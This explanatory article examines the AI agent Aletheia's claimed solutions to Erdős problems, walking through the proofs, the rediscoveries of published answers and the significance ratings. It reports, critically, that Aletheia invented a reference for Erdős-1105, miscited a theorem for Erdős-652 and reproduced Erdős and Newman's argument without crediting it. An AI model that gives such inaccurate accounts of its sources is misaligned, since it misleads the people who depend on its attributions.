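The paper also became a test for automatic translation into Lean. *LeanMarathon*, from June 2026, describes a team of AI agents that worked through this paper and another on Erdős problems. In three unattended runs, the agents proved all seven target theorems, and 258 theorems and lemmas in total, with no gaps. Before the main proof work begins, one agent checks that each Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, so that the others don't spend hours proving the wrong thing. Harmonic's Aristotle, which had found the proof of Erdős-124, failed on both papers after tens of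 hours.

A month later, *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), the documentation for a ByteDance language model, included another AI proof of Erdős-1051. The proof also combines the remaining sum with the cancellation trick, to show that if the sum were a fraction with denominator Q, each term would be at most 2Q times the product of all the earlier ones. This is the jump limit from step 4 with a slightly larger constant. Aletheia's solution had been public since January, so the second system may not have found the idea independently.

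## Three smaller answers that appeared to be new: Erdős-652, 654 and 1040

The other three answers that DeepMind's team classed as new are simpler than the one for Erdős-1051. All three concern points in the plane. One adds a few lines of algebra to a published theorem, and the other two are counterexamples that need little advanced mathematics. Only the answer to Erdős-652 settles a whole problem, but its novelty is the most doubtful, because a theorem from 2021 already implied it.

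### Erdős-652: points with few distances

Among n points in the plane, how many can have unusually few different distances to the other points?

One point can have a count of 1, if all the others lie on a circle around it, but two points can't both have low counts when n is large. Suppose point A has count a and point B has count b. Every other point then lies on one of the a circles around A and one of the b circles around B. Two circles with different centres cross at most twice, so there are at most 2ab other points. The larger of a and b must therefore be at least about √(n/2), which is about 71 for 10,000 points.

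Erdős first guessed that a third point's count would have to grow faster than √n. According to Bloom, in *Erdős Problem #652*, Elekes disproved this by showing that, for any fixed k and all large n, some arrangement of n points includes k points whose counts are all below a constant times √n. Let α_k be the smallest constant that works for k points. Erdős-652 asks whether α_k grows without limit as k increases.

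Aletheia answered yes. Comparing two centres at a time, as above, gives √(n/2) however many centres there are, so the proof has to use all k of them together:

1. Choose an arrangement in which k points, the centres, each have fewer than α_k√n different distances.
2. Around each centre, draw one circle for each of its distances. This makes fewer than kα_k√n circles.
3. Count the incidences, which are pairs made up of a point and a circle through it. Each of the other n − k points lies on one circle around every centre, so there are at least k(n − k) incidences. With 1,000 points and 10 centres, that is 9,900.
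4. Apply a 1998 theorem of Pach and Sharir. It limits the incidences between n points and N circles to a constant times n^(3/5)N^(4/5) + n + N.
5. Put in kα_k√n for N. The powers of n in the main term combine to give n(kα_k)^(4/5). Dividing everything by n and letting n grow shows that k is at most a constant times (kα_k)^(4/5) + 1.

So kα_k is at least of order k^(5/4), which means α_k is at least of order k^(1/4). This settles the question, although the guaranteed growth is slow, since doubling the lower bound takes 16 times as many centres.

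Feng and colleagues had to correct the citation behind step 4. Aletheia attributed the theorem to "Theorem 2.1" of a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but the team could not find that result. The 1998 paper has a similar theorem, but with exponents of 3/5 and 4/5, where Aletheia had used 2/3 for both. The theorem does give 2/3 for both exponents when applied to straight lines, because two points determine a line, whereas a circle requires three. With the wrong exponents, step 5 would give a bound of order k^(1/2), which is stronger than the cited theorem can prove for circles. The answer still holds because Erdős asked only whether α_k grows, not how fast.

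The team also fixed a smaller flaw. The output worked with α_k + ε and then let ε shrink to 0, although the required size of n can depend on ε. The printed proof uses α_k itself. Keeping ε fixed at 1 would also have worked, since α_k + 1 grows without limit only if α_k does.

#### Was the answer new?

While the team was writing its paper, GPT-5.2 Pro produced another solution, using a 2021 theorem by Mathialagan. Under this theorem, if there are k points and n others, with k between 2 and n^(1/3), at least one of the k points has at least a constant times √(kn) different distances to the n others. Applying this to the k points with the fewest different distances immediately shows that α_k is at least of order k^(1/2). This bound is stronger than Aletheia's corrected one and happens to match what the wrong exponents would have given.

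By 18 January 2026, 11 days before DeepMind's team submitted its paper, Bloom had marked the problem as proved and given Mathialagan's theorem as the reason. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Aletheia's answer immediately reduces the problem to existing literature, but they still list it as a first correct solution. That is defensible if a problem counts as unsolved until somebody writes down the final step. Aletheia may well have been the first to connect Erdős's question with a theorem that answers it.

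But a published theorem already gave a better answer than Aletheia's to the question of whether α_k grows, so it seems fairer to count Erdős-652 among the problems the literature had already settled. That leaves three apparently new answers from the December run, of which only the one to Erdős-1051 is complete.

### Erdős-654: no four points on a circle

Erdős-654 also involves counting distances, but it concerns the point with the *highest* count. If no four of n points lie on a circle, must some point have nearly n different distances to the others? More exactly, must the highest count, as a share of n, approach 100% as n grows?

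A lower bound of about n/3 is easy to prove. Any circle centred on one of the points passes through at most three others, so every point has at least (n − 1)/3 different distances to the other points. Erdős asked for three times as many, and in the 1997 paper that poses the question he admitted that this was "perhaps too optimistic".

Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on the vertical axis, at heights ±3^10, ±3^11, ±3^12 and so on, and the other half on the horizontal axis, at ±2^10, ±2^11, ±2^12 and so on. If each axis uses m exponents, there are 4m points.

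No circle passes through four of these points. A circle crosses a straight line at most twice, so it would have to pass through two points on each axis. By the power of a point theorem, the product of the two points' distances from the origin would be the same for both axes. A power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible because one is odd and the other even.

The points 2^j and −2^j on the horizontal axis are mirror images across the vertical axis, so any point on the vertical axis is equally far from both. The 2m points on the horizontal axis therefore contribute only m distinct distances from that point. The other 2m − 1 points on the vertical axis contribute at most 2m − 1 more, so the total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n. The same argument works for points on the horizontal axis.

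With 40 points, m is 10 and the exponents run from 10 to 19. A point has at most 10 different distances to the other axis and 19 to its own, or 29 out of a possible 39. Only six of the 40 points reach 29. The point at height 3^10, for example, has only 28 because it is 2 × 3^10 away from both −3^10 and 3^11. Adding more points doesn't help, because the share of possible distances stays below 75% for every m.

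The printed proof is longer than necessary. Much of it shows that distances along an axis are whole numbers while distances between the axes are irrational, so the two kinds never coincide. The count doesn't depend on this, since a coincidence could only lower the total. The only reason to avoid small exponents is that the right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 would give a whole-number distance between the axes.

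#### Why it counts as partial

Aletheia fully answered the question as Bloom's site worded it at the time. Feng and colleagues still classify the answer as partial, because Erdős had also asked about points in "general position", where no three lie on a line. Aletheia's counterexample puts all its points on two lines, so it doesn't apply to that case. Aletheia also identified the extra condition and offered an answer for it, but that answer was wrong and the team left it out.

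According to *Problem #654*, a copy of Bloom's page from 16 January 2026, Erdős asked a much weaker question in 1987, and again with Pach in 1990. He asked whether, if no three points lie on a line, some point must have at least (1/3 + c)n distances for some fixed c above 0. Aletheia's example wouldn't refute that even if three points on a line were allowed, since each of its points has close to 3n/4 distances.

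The same page reports that Erdős and Pach expected nearly n distances if every circle *centred on one of the points* passes through at most two others. Aletheia's example meets this condition, which the otherwise superfluous part of the proof helps to show. Such a circle can pass through at most two points on each axis, and it can't pass through points on both axes because distances along an axis never equal distances between axes. So the example also refutes this suggestion, unless Erdős and Pach were still assuming that no three points lie on a line, which the page doesn't make clear.

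For points in general position, even slight improvements on n/3 are hard to prove. *A refinement of Szemerédi's distinct-distance bound for points in general position* (2026), from November, proves that n points with no three on a line determine at least ⌊n/3⌋ + 1 different distances, where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down, so 40 points determine at least 14. The theorem counts distances across the whole set, not from a single point, and it allows four points on a circle, so it doesn't answer the remaining version of Erdős-654. But if one point had (1/3 + c)n distances, the total for the whole set would be well above this bound.

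### Erdős-1040: where polynomials are small

Erdős-1040 is about polynomials of the form f(z) = (z − z₁)(z − z₂)…(z − zₙ), where z is a complex number, or a point in the plane. The size of f(z) is the product of the distances from z to the zeros z₁, …, zₙ. This product is less than 1 close to a zero and large far from all of them. The area of the region where it is less than 1 depends on where the zeros are.

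Suppose that the zeros must come from a given infinite set F, with repeats allowed. Erdős, Herzog and Piranian asked in 1958 whether how small the area can get depends only on the "transfinite diameter" of F. In particular, they asked whether the area can get arbitrarily close to 0 whenever the transfinite diameter is at least 1.

The transfinite diameter of F measures how far apart many points of F can be from one another. It is the limit, as n grows, of the largest possible geometric mean of the pairwise distances between n points of F. For a disc of radius r it is r, and for a line segment of length 4 it is 1. According to *Problem #1040*, another copy of Bloom's page, Erdős and his co-authors found that the answer to their question is yes for segments and discs.

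#### Aletheia's two sets

Aletheia showed that transfinite diameter doesn't determine the smallest area. Its counterexample consists of two sets that both have transfinite diameter 0:

- F₁ contains 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.
- F₂ contains all of F₁ and a second copy of it, shifted a distance R to the right.

The points of F₁ crowd together near 0, so as you choose more of them, nearly all the pairs end up extremely close together and the geometric mean of the distances falls to 0. In F₂, up to about half of the pairs can be roughly R apart, but the distances within each cluster still shrink toward 0, so the mean does too. Aletheia stated without proof or citation that such sets have transfinite diameter 0, and the team added a reference.

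For F₁ the area is always at least π/4, or about 0.785. All the zeros lie between 0 and 1, so they are all within 1/2 of the point 1/2. Any z less than 1/2 from that point is therefore less than 1 from every zero, and the product of those distances is also less than 1. The region therefore contains the disc of radius 1/2 around that point, which has area π/4.

For F₂, the polynomial z(z − R), with zeros at 0 and R, is enough. Near one zero, the distance to the other is about R, so the product of the two distances is less than 1 only in two small patches, each extending about 1/R from a zero. Aletheia calculated that their total area is at most 2π/(R² − 4). This is about 0.299 when R = 5, far below 0.785, and it falls towards 0 as R increases. The estimate doesn't use the fractions, which are included because the problem requires an infinite set.

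Ghosh and Ramachandran (2026), in *A note on the Erdős minimal area problem*, showed that the answer is the same for larger sets, not just in the extreme case of transfinite diameter 0. They give counterexamples at every transfinite diameter between 0 and 1 by comparing a disc with two short segments far apart.

A disc of radius 0.9 has transfinite diameter 0.9. Every point within 0.1 of its centre is less than 1 from every possible zero, so the area is always at least π × 0.1², or about 0.031. Two segments of length about 0.16, starting 10 to the left and 10 to the right of the origin and pointing away from it, together also have transfinite diameter 0.9. But with one zero at −10 and one at 10, Aletheia's formula with R = 20 puts the area below 0.016.

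Ghosh and Ramachandran credit the earlier example to an AI-assisted preprint. So specialists working on the same problem months later cited Aletheia's example rather than an older one, which is decent evidence that it was new.

#### The part Aletheia got wrong

Aletheia also tried to determine whether the area can always get close to 0 when the transfinite diameter is at least 1. It relied on a published partial result that needs additional assumptions about F, so the argument didn't cover every set, and the team omitted it. The result apparently came from *On the area of polynomial lemniscates* (2025), by Krishnapur, Lundberg and Ramachandran. (A lemniscate is the region or its boundary.) One of their theorems gives the desired answer at transfinite diameter exactly 1, but only if the set is a bounded region with a smooth edge.

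In April 2026, Ghosh and Ramachandran completed this part by proving that the answer is yes for every closed and bounded set with transfinite diameter greater than 1. They place the zeros so that the product of the distances between them is as large as possible. If the transfinite diameter is t, the polynomial's slope at each of its n zeros is then at least t^(n−1). The polynomial rises so steeply that its absolute value is less than 1 only on tiny patches around the zeros. In the long run, each extra zero divides the smallest possible area by about t², so by about 4 when t = 2.

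This argument fails when t is exactly 1, because t^(n−1) is then 1 for every n. For the disc of radius 1, the same rule places the zeros at equal intervals around the edge, and the area never falls below a fixed positive amount. Erdős, Herzog and Piranian had proved that other polynomials can bring the area arbitrarily close to 0 for this disc, but Ghosh and Ramachandran note that no explicit sequence of such polynomials is known yet. The smallest area falls very slowly, roughly like 1/log n. In their revision of 27 August, Ghosh and Ramachandran left the general case of transfinite diameter 1 open.

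Nine days later, Tzachristas (2026) proved it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *A solution to the Erdős Problem #1040*. The proof replaces individual zeros with a continuous spread of weight over the set. The weighted average of the log distance from z to the zeros corresponds to log |f(z)| divided by the number of zeros, so f is small where this average is negative. When the transfinite diameter is 1, the most natural spread makes the average exactly 0, the borderline value, on almost all of the set. Tzachristas shifts a little of the weight to make the average positive everywhere outside a region of arbitrarily small area, then approximates the new spread with a finite number of zeros. The proof gives no explicit polynomials and no estimate of how many zeros they need.

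That left only unbounded sets, which are easy. Such a set contains pairs of points arbitrarily far apart, and a polynomial with zeros at two distant points gives a tiny area, for the same reason that Aletheia's z(z − R) does.

Erdős-1040 therefore has a complete answer. When the transfinite diameter is 1 or more, the area can always get arbitrarily close to 0. Below 1, two sets with the same transfinite diameter can have different smallest areas, and Aletheia's example covers the case where that diameter is 0.

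## Nine answers that were already known

People had already worked out nine of Aletheia's 13 meaningfully correct answers. In five cases, the agent found the published solution and cited it. In the other four, it wrote its own argument, and DeepMind's team later discovered that someone else had already solved the problem or come very close.

### Why the search took so long

A specialist can read a proof and decide whether it works, but a search for earlier solutions has no clear end point, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. It's also hard to know where to look. The earlier solutions to these nine problems included a contest question, a comment under a different Erdős problem, a blog post, a passing remark in a 1981 paper, a doctoral thesis and a manuscript its author never published. Easy results are especially hard to find, since people tend to mention them in passing,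 without a title or abstract that a search could pick up.

The number of apparently new answers therefore kept falling. Feng and colleagues had nine at one stage, but lost some as they searched the literature and more after they showed the solutions privately to outside experts. The paper first appeared with five, and the revision of 5 February 2026 cut these to four. The comment accompanying this revision on the preprint server arXiv gives the number as five, but the abstract and the results table both give four. The table lists the four problems by number, so four is the figure to trust. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), a survey from November, also credits Aletheia with four.

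The paper doesn't list the original nine answers. Four remained and four turned out to be rediscoveries, so the team must have removed at least one for another reason. It may have answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, since the team was removing such answers at the same time.

### Erdős-397: a contest problem

The central binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. It is 2, 6, 20 and 70 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of these numbers equals another such product, with no n used twice.

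Aletheia found infinitely many. For every whole number k from 3 upwards,

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

With k = 3, the left side uses {3, 4, 50} and the right side {2, 6, 49}. C(49) and C(50) have about 30 digits each, but only their ratio matters. C(x) is always 4 − 2/x times C(x − 1), so C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). The other factors are 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. Since 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, the two sides are equal.

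The same calculation works for every k. The four smaller coefficients leave the left side too small by a factor of 4 − 1/(2k − 1)². C(x) is larger than C(x − 1) by exactly this factor if x = 2(2k − 1)² = 8k² − 8k + 2.

After the December run but before DeepMind published, other people got the same identity from GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, a page of Lean statements, credits it to Somani, who used ChatGPT. Its formula is Aletheia's with k replaced by a + 1. According to the same page, someone had earlier asked the question on MathOverflow, where Elkies replied with a different construction. It isn't clear whether his method gives infinitely many solutions, though Bloom believes it can.

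The identity then turned out to be essentially the answer to Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for its IMO team. One person had commented on a forum page about that test that the problem was "too easy". Feng and colleagues say they could prove the date of Aletheia's solution from internal logs but are content to cede priority. They conclude that solving some open Erdős problems can be completely elementary.

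There may be another precedent. In *Diophantine equations involving normalized binomial mid-coefficients* (2013), Yang, Togbé and Wu report infinitely many pairs of equal products of normalized central binomial coefficients, meaning C(n) divided by 4ⁿ, for every number of factors above two. Dividing by these powers of 4 doesn't affect whether the products are equal if the indices on both sides have the same sum. Aletheia's always do (3 + 4 + 50 and 2 + 6 + 49 are both 57), so its identity also solves their equation. Their solutions would answer Erdős's question only if the powers of 4 cancel and no index appears twice.

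### Erdős-935: a comment on another page

A whole number is powerful if each of its prime factors divides it at least twice, as in 72 = 2³ × 3². A number's powerful part is what remains after removing the primes that divide it only once, so the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 72.

Erdős-935 consists of three questions about the powerful part of a product of consecutive numbers, n(n + 1)…(n + ℓ). Aletheia answered yes to the second, which asks whether, for ℓ at least 2, the powerful part divided by n² can get arbitrarily large. Any longer product contains n(n + 1)(n + 2), so it's enough to prove this for three numbers.

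The proof starts with pairs of consecutive powerful numbers, such as (8, 9), (288, 289) and (9800, 9801), which are listed in the online glossary entry *powerful number*. These three pairs come from the Pell equation x² − 8y² = 1, whose first solutions (x, y) in positive integers are (3, 1), (17, 6) and (99, 35). If n = 8y², then n is powerful, and so is n + 1 = x². Together they contribute n(n + 1), already more than n², to the powerful part of the product.

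The remaining task is to find solutions where n + 2 also has a large powerful part. For n = 8 and n = 288 it doesn't, since 10 = 2 × 5 and 290 = 2 × 5 × 29. But 9802 = 2 × 13² × 29, so n = 9800 gives a powerful part more than 169 times n². Aletheia proved that for every prime p that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8, such as 5, 13, 29 and 37, there is a solution where n + 2 is a multiple of p². This is because the remainders of x on division by p² repeat in a cycle as one goes through the solutions, and the cycle always includes an x for which n + 2 = x² + 1 is a multiple of p². There are infinitely many such primes, so the ratio of the powerful part to n² has no upper limit.

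Looking for an n + 2 that is powerful outright would be unrealistic. van Doorn (2026), in *Three-term arithmetic progressions of consecutive powerful numbers*, cites a conjecture of Erdős, Mollin and Walsh that three consecutive whole numbers are never all powerful. There is no counterexample below 10²², according to primereboot.pages.dev's copy of Bloom's page on it.

Feng and colleagues rate the argument as a graduate-student exercise. Aletheia added the part about n + 2, but the first half was already known. When Erdős asked Kurt Mahler whether there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring powerful numbers, Mahler immediately pointed to this same Pell equation. According to the copy of the Erdős-935 page on primereboot.pages.dev, Mahler's result keeps the ratio from falling permanently below 1.

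Van Doorn had already posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment under Erdős-367, which contains an almost identical question. A search of the Erdős-935 page wouldn't have turned up that comment. DeepMind's team missed it and presented the answer as new in January. Van Doorn told them after the paper came out, and they reclassified the answer.

### Erdős-659: one missing shape

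The problem in Erdős-659 is to find n points in the plane that have at most a constant times n/√(log n) different distances between them, but at least three different distances among any four of the points.

The standard example of a set of points with few distinct distances is a square grid, which Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) gives as an exercise. But the four corners of a square have only two distances, the side and the diagonal, so a grid fails the second condition. The problem is to find a different regular pattern that has as few distances as the grid but contains no four points with only two distances between them.

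The six shapes to avoid are the square, four shapes that contain an equilateral triangle, and a trapezoid formed by four corners of a regular pentagon. Peter Winkler once set finding all six as a puzzle and warned that "nearly everyone misses at least one", according to Solipsys' *Four points* (2017).

Aletheia took its pattern from Q(√−7), the numbers a + b√−7 with a and b rational. In the plane, each row of points is a distance √7/2 above the last and half a unit to the right, with points one unit apart within a row. The proof has these steps:

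1. The squared distance between two points m steps apart along the rows and k rows apart is m² + mk + 2k², which is always a whole number.
2. Take the n points nearest the origin. Their squared distances are at most a constant times n.
3. By a theorem that Paul Bernays proved in 1912, only about a constant times X/√(log X) of the whole numbers up to X have the form m² + mk + 2k². The set therefore has few enough distances.
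4. In the pentagon's trapezoid, the squared diagonal is about 2.618 times the squared side. The exact ratio is irrational, so both squares can't be whole numbers.
5. Squares and equilateral triangles would require rotating the pattern's points by 90° or 60°. Aletheia showed that this needs √−1 or √−3, and Q(√−7) contains neither.

Another way to rule out squares is to compare areas. The area of any parallelogram with its corners in the pattern is a whole multiple of the irrational number √7/2, but a square's area is its side squared, which would have to be a whole number.

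While searching the literature, the team found a 16 July 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer with essentially the same result. Sheffer and Ben Lund had used a grid stretched by √2 in one direction. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 659* traces that pattern to a 2006 paper by Moree and Osburn. Sheffer and Lund weren't trying to settle all of Erdős's problem. They ruled out squares and equilateral triangles but didn't mention the pentagon's trapezoid.

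On 13 January 2026, before DeepMind published, Benjamin Grayzel of Dartmouth College posted a complete solution on Bloom's site, also using the √2 grid. In *Solution to a Problem of Erdős Concerning Distances and Points*, Grayzel (2026) credits Gemini 3.0 with the core idea, including the observation that the grid excludes the trapezoid, and thanks Winkler for his comments. In a later account, *erdos 659*, he recalls that his heart was pounding when he saw the page turn green with two replies from Terence Tao. He writes that he then realized the gap was "much smaller" than he had thought, consisting only of the trapezoid, and that the result doesn't really matter on its own.

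DeepMind classified this answer strictly. The earlier work lacked a case that Aletheia's December answer covered, so one could call Aletheia's the first complete solution, although Grayzel's was the first made public. For Erdős-652, a 2021 theorem already implied more than Aletheia proved, but the team still counts that answer as new. Swapping the two classifications would leave the total at four.

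### Erdős-1089: a remark from 1981

Erdős-1089 also concerns distances, but in spaces of many dimensions. Let g be the smallest number such that any g points in d-dimensional space have at least n different distances between them. Erdős asked for an estimate of g and, in particular, whether g/d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d grows.

The limit exists, and for n at least 2 it is 1/(n − 1)!. For n = 2, g is one more than the largest number of points that can all be the same distance apart. That number is three in the plane, four in ordinary space and d + 1 in d dimensions, so g is d + 2. As d grows, g/d approaches 1, which is 1/1!.

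For larger n, write s for n − 1 and consider sets with at most s different distances. Aletheia trapped their maximum size between two bounds:

- The lower bound comes from lists of d + 1 zeros and ones that contain exactly s ones. Each list gives the coordinates of a point. The coordinates always add up to s, so the points fit in a d-dimensional slice of the larger space. Two lists with k ones in common are at a squared distance of 2(s − k), and k can be anything from 0 to s − 1, which allows at most s distances. The number of points is the number of ways to choose s places out of d + 1.
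- The upper bound is a 1983 theorem of Bannai, Bannai and Stanton. A set with at most s distances can't have more points than there are ways to choose s things out of d + s.

For d = 100 and s = 2, the bounds are 5,050 and 5,151. Both grow like d^s/s!, which gives the limit.

The team's specialists eventually found the same answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who don't seem to have known that Erdős had asked the question in 1975. Aletheia didn't cite that paper, but it did cite the 1983 sequel. The team replaced Aletheia's rough account of the upper bound with a reference to the theorem in the sequel.

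### The five that Aletheia looked up

Aletheia identified the other five solutions as existing work. The best known is Erdős-333, which briefly drew attention to GPT-5.2 Pro.

In 1980, Erdős and Graham published a question about sets of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that the set's share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. They asked whether, for every such set A, there is a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, and the count of B's members up to N becomes negligible compared with √N.

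After DeepMind's team had done its initial grading, people on social media celebrated a GPT-5.2 Pro answer to this problem as the first fully AI-generated solution of an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues call the mistake an honest oversight. They knew the problem had a published answer because Aletheia had already found it, and a user called KoishiChan posted the correction on Bloom's site for the team.

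The answer follows from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman. Their Theorem 2 shows that most sets of a given size among the numbers up to N need a large B, because there are too few small sets B and the sums from each one cover too few of the possible sets A. For most sets with about N^0.6 members, B needs at least √N/2 members once N is large. Combining such sets at widely spaced scales gives an infinite A of density zero for which no sparse enough B exists. According to primereboot's *Problem #333*, a copy of Bloom's page, the same paper gives a positive answer when A is the set of square numbers, and Erdős and Graham seem to have overlooked what Theorem 2 implied.

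Oddly, Aletheia went through Erdős and Newman's argument without crediting them, then listed their paper in the last line.

The other four are more routine:

- **Erdős-591** is about infinite orderings. Take a collection of points in an order of the type called ω^(ω²), which is far longer than the order of the whole numbers, and colour each link between two points red or blue. Must there be either a blue triangle or a subset of the same order type with only red links? The answer is yes. Carl Darby and Rene Schipperus proved it independently. Darby never published his proof, but a 1999 paper of his records the result, and Schipperus published a stronger one in 2010. Aletheia added a true statement about groups of five points with all their links blue, but its argument for it was invalid and the team cut it.
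- **Erdős-705** concerns graphs in the plane whose links all have length 1. If such a graph has no short loops, are three colours always enough to give linked points different colours? Paul O'Donnell showed in a 1999 thesis at Rutgers, and in a two-part article the following year, that they aren't. However long the shortest loop must be, some graph of this kind needs four.
- **Erdős-992** starts with an increasing sequence of whole numbers, multiplies each by a number α and keeps only the part after the decimal point. For almost every α, are the first N results spread so evenly that the count in any interval is off by little more than √N? Erdős allowed an extra factor, provided that it grows more slowly than any fixed power of log N. István Berkes and Walter Philipp answered no in 1994. For one of their sequences, the error keeps returning to the order of √(N log N), and the extra factor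 √(log N) is too large.
- **Erdős-1105** asks how many colours one can use on the links between n points without creating a loop or a path of a given length whose links all have different colours. Montellano-Ballesteros and Neumann-Lara settled loops in 2005. Yuan settled paths in a 2021 manuscript that Bloom's page already mentioned. Aletheia supplied publication details for the manuscript, but nobody had published it.

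Of the five, only Erdős-1105 included an invented reference. That is a reasonable record for an agent whose base model used to make up whole papers, though the sample is small.

### Subconscious plagiarism

A language model's training data contains much of the mathematical literature, so the model can reproduce an argument from it without looking anything up or crediting the source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". A person can do the same with an argument half remembered from a lecture, but colleagues can ask where the idea came from.

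The team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning on the four rediscoveries for signs that it had opened the earlier solutions, and found none. This makes direct copying during the run unlikely, but Aletheia could still have found an argument on another web page that didn't name its source, or learned it in training.

Van Doorn posted his comment on Erdős-367 after the knowledge cutoff of Aletheia's base model, so it can't have been in the training data. According to the logs, Aletheia didn't open the page either. It therefore couldn't have copied van Doorn's text, which makes Erdős-935 the best-documented case of independent work among the four. But this doesn't rule out other sources. The Pell equation trick is standard, and Mahler's version of it was almost certainly in the training data. The finishing argument uses basic properties of the same equation and may well appear in some older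 source that nobody has connected with Erdős.

For Erdős-1089, the cutoff can't rule out that Aletheia had already seen the remark by Bannai and Bannai, which had been in print for 44 years. The logs contain no record of Aletheia opening the 1981 paper, but it mentions the 1983 sequel many times in its reasoning, and the two papers' bibliographic details are extremely similar. Feng and colleagues consider this "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism.

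They may be a little too harsh on the agent. Aletheia cited the 1983 paper for the upper bound, which is the difficult half of the proof. Given that theorem, the lower bound needs only a good set of points, and lists of zeros and ones are a natural choice. The repeated mentions of the sequel are therefore as consistent with an independent derivation as with a partly remembered one. But they do show that the model could draw on the surrounding literature, which makes it harder to believe that the 1981 remark played no part.

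The other two cases fall in between. Sheffer's blog post had been online for 11 years when Aletheia ran, but Aletheia used a different pattern of points and covered a shape the post left out. The Chinese contest problem was also old, and Aletheia's identity for Erdős-397 is essentially the same as the contest's. However, anyone who starts with k, k − 1, 2k and 2k − 2 would have to reach the same formula, because only one pair of consecutive larger numbers can balance the products. The match is therefore less suspicious than it looks, even though GPT-5.2 Pro produced the same identity.

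Logs don't always make clear even what a model did during a run. When another DeepMind model solved the stronger version of Erdős-75 with a 1982 argument, the team struggled to tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it. The question became moot once they learned the problem statement was wrong.

A more decisive test would be to train a model without the earlier source and see whether it still finds the argument. That would be very expensive for a large model and would also require removing every paraphrase from the training data. Using a model whose training cutoff predates the source is easier but works only for recent sources.

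Feng and colleagues believe that mathematics papers should always have human authors, even if an AI produced all the mathematics and it is correct. An author has to answer for the attributions as well as the proofs, and in their view only a person can do that.

The same worry came up over much bigger results in August 2026, when OpenAI released its Astra model's solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. According to Liu, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. The Lean proofs settled whether the results were correct, but not whose ideas they were.

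### Why nobody had noticed

Feng and colleagues say that in their experience, mathematicians today very rarely publish a result that turns out to duplicate an old one. AI work on Erdős problems often duplicates old results, and they think one reason is that the solutions are too simple to attract attention when people find them. Mathematicians don't usually write papers about contest identities, for example, and Bannai and Bannai mentioned the answer to Erdős-1089 only in a remark. The team suspects that people also found the four apparently new answers years ago, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, but didn't think them worth publishing.

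This can happen without any AI. Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to Erdős-707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

This explanation fits the four rediscoveries but not most of the literature finds. O'Donnell's graphs, Schipperus's theorem and the work of Berkes and Philipp were substantial research, published under titles that named their subjects, and specialists presumably knew them. They were missing from Bloom's database because one person can't follow every field, and because a specialist in infinite orderings has no particular reason to check a website of Erdős problems.

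People and AI systems probably also choose problems differently. A mathematician usually works on a question in their own area and knows most of what others have tried. Aletheia attempted all 700 problems, in fields from set theory to the geometry of polynomials, and the answers that survived were naturally to the easy questions, which somebody is most likely to have answered before.

Such duplication is a problem for anyone who uses open problems to test AI. Epoch AI used open problems in its Erdős benchmark partly so that models couldn't repeat a full solution from the literature. But for nine of Aletheia's 13 successes on problems marked "open", the literature already contained a complete or nearly complete solution. Epoch's 68 problems should be safer because Bloom picked harder ones, whose solutions specialists are more likely to remember.

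### What a literature find is worth

Gowers (2026) writes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that it was possible early on to laugh off AI's successes with Erdős problems, partly because many of the "solutions" consisted of a model noticing an answer already in the literature. Such finds deserve to be dismissed as evidence of mathematical ability. Aletheia's answers to Erdős-705 and Erdős-992 required little more than recognizing that a theorem matched a question.

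These nine answers are useful to mathematicians even though they were already known. When Aletheia ran, the answer to Erdős-705 had been in print for 25 years and the answer to Erdős-992 for 31. Anyone who trusted the "open" label could have lost months on either problem.

A solution found in the literature is also easier to check than a new proof. If a journal has published the theorem, referees have normally reviewed the argument, so the reader mainly has to confirm that the theorem exists and answers the question. Finding it can also save other people from a mistake, as happened when the team corrected the claim about Erdős-333.

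The finds vary in value, though. For Erdős-1105, Bloom's page already listed the manuscript on paths, so only the 2005 paper on loops was new to it.

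## How significant the results were and how the yield compares

A count of solved problems doesn't show how important they are, so in their broader paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues rated each result on how much of the mathematics came from the AI and how much it matters to mathematicians. They gave the four apparently new answers to Erdős problems the highest ratings for autonomy but low ratings for significance. It is harder to judge whether four was a good yield, because other AI projects worked on different problems and often didn't report how many attempts had failed.

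### The two scales

The ratings follow the example of the numbered levels that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. Autonomy has three grades:

- H means that people produced the core of the mathematics and the AI did something minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof.
- C means that people and the AI both contributed something essential.
- A means that the AI produced the core without essential human help.

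Significance runs from 0 to 4:

| Level | Meaning | Results on Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, about right for an Olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős-652, 654, 1040 |
| 1 | A new result, but too slight for a research paper | Erdős-1051 |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal | The general theorem that grew out of Erdős-1051 |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the five leading general journals | None |
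| 4 | A landmark of its generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

The answers to Erdős-652, 654 and 1040 are therefore A0, and the answer to Erdős-1051 is A1. The general theorem is C2, because people did much of the work. Feng and colleagues' experts judged that none of the four answers would make a research paper on its own.

The March version of the paper is inconsistent about Erdős-935. Its summary table omits the problem, but its discussion of the scales still rates the answer A0 alongside the other three. That rating is almost certainly left over from January, when the team thought the answer was new. The same version lists Erdős-935 among the rediscoveries, and it leaves Erdős-397 unrated because the solution was already in the literature.

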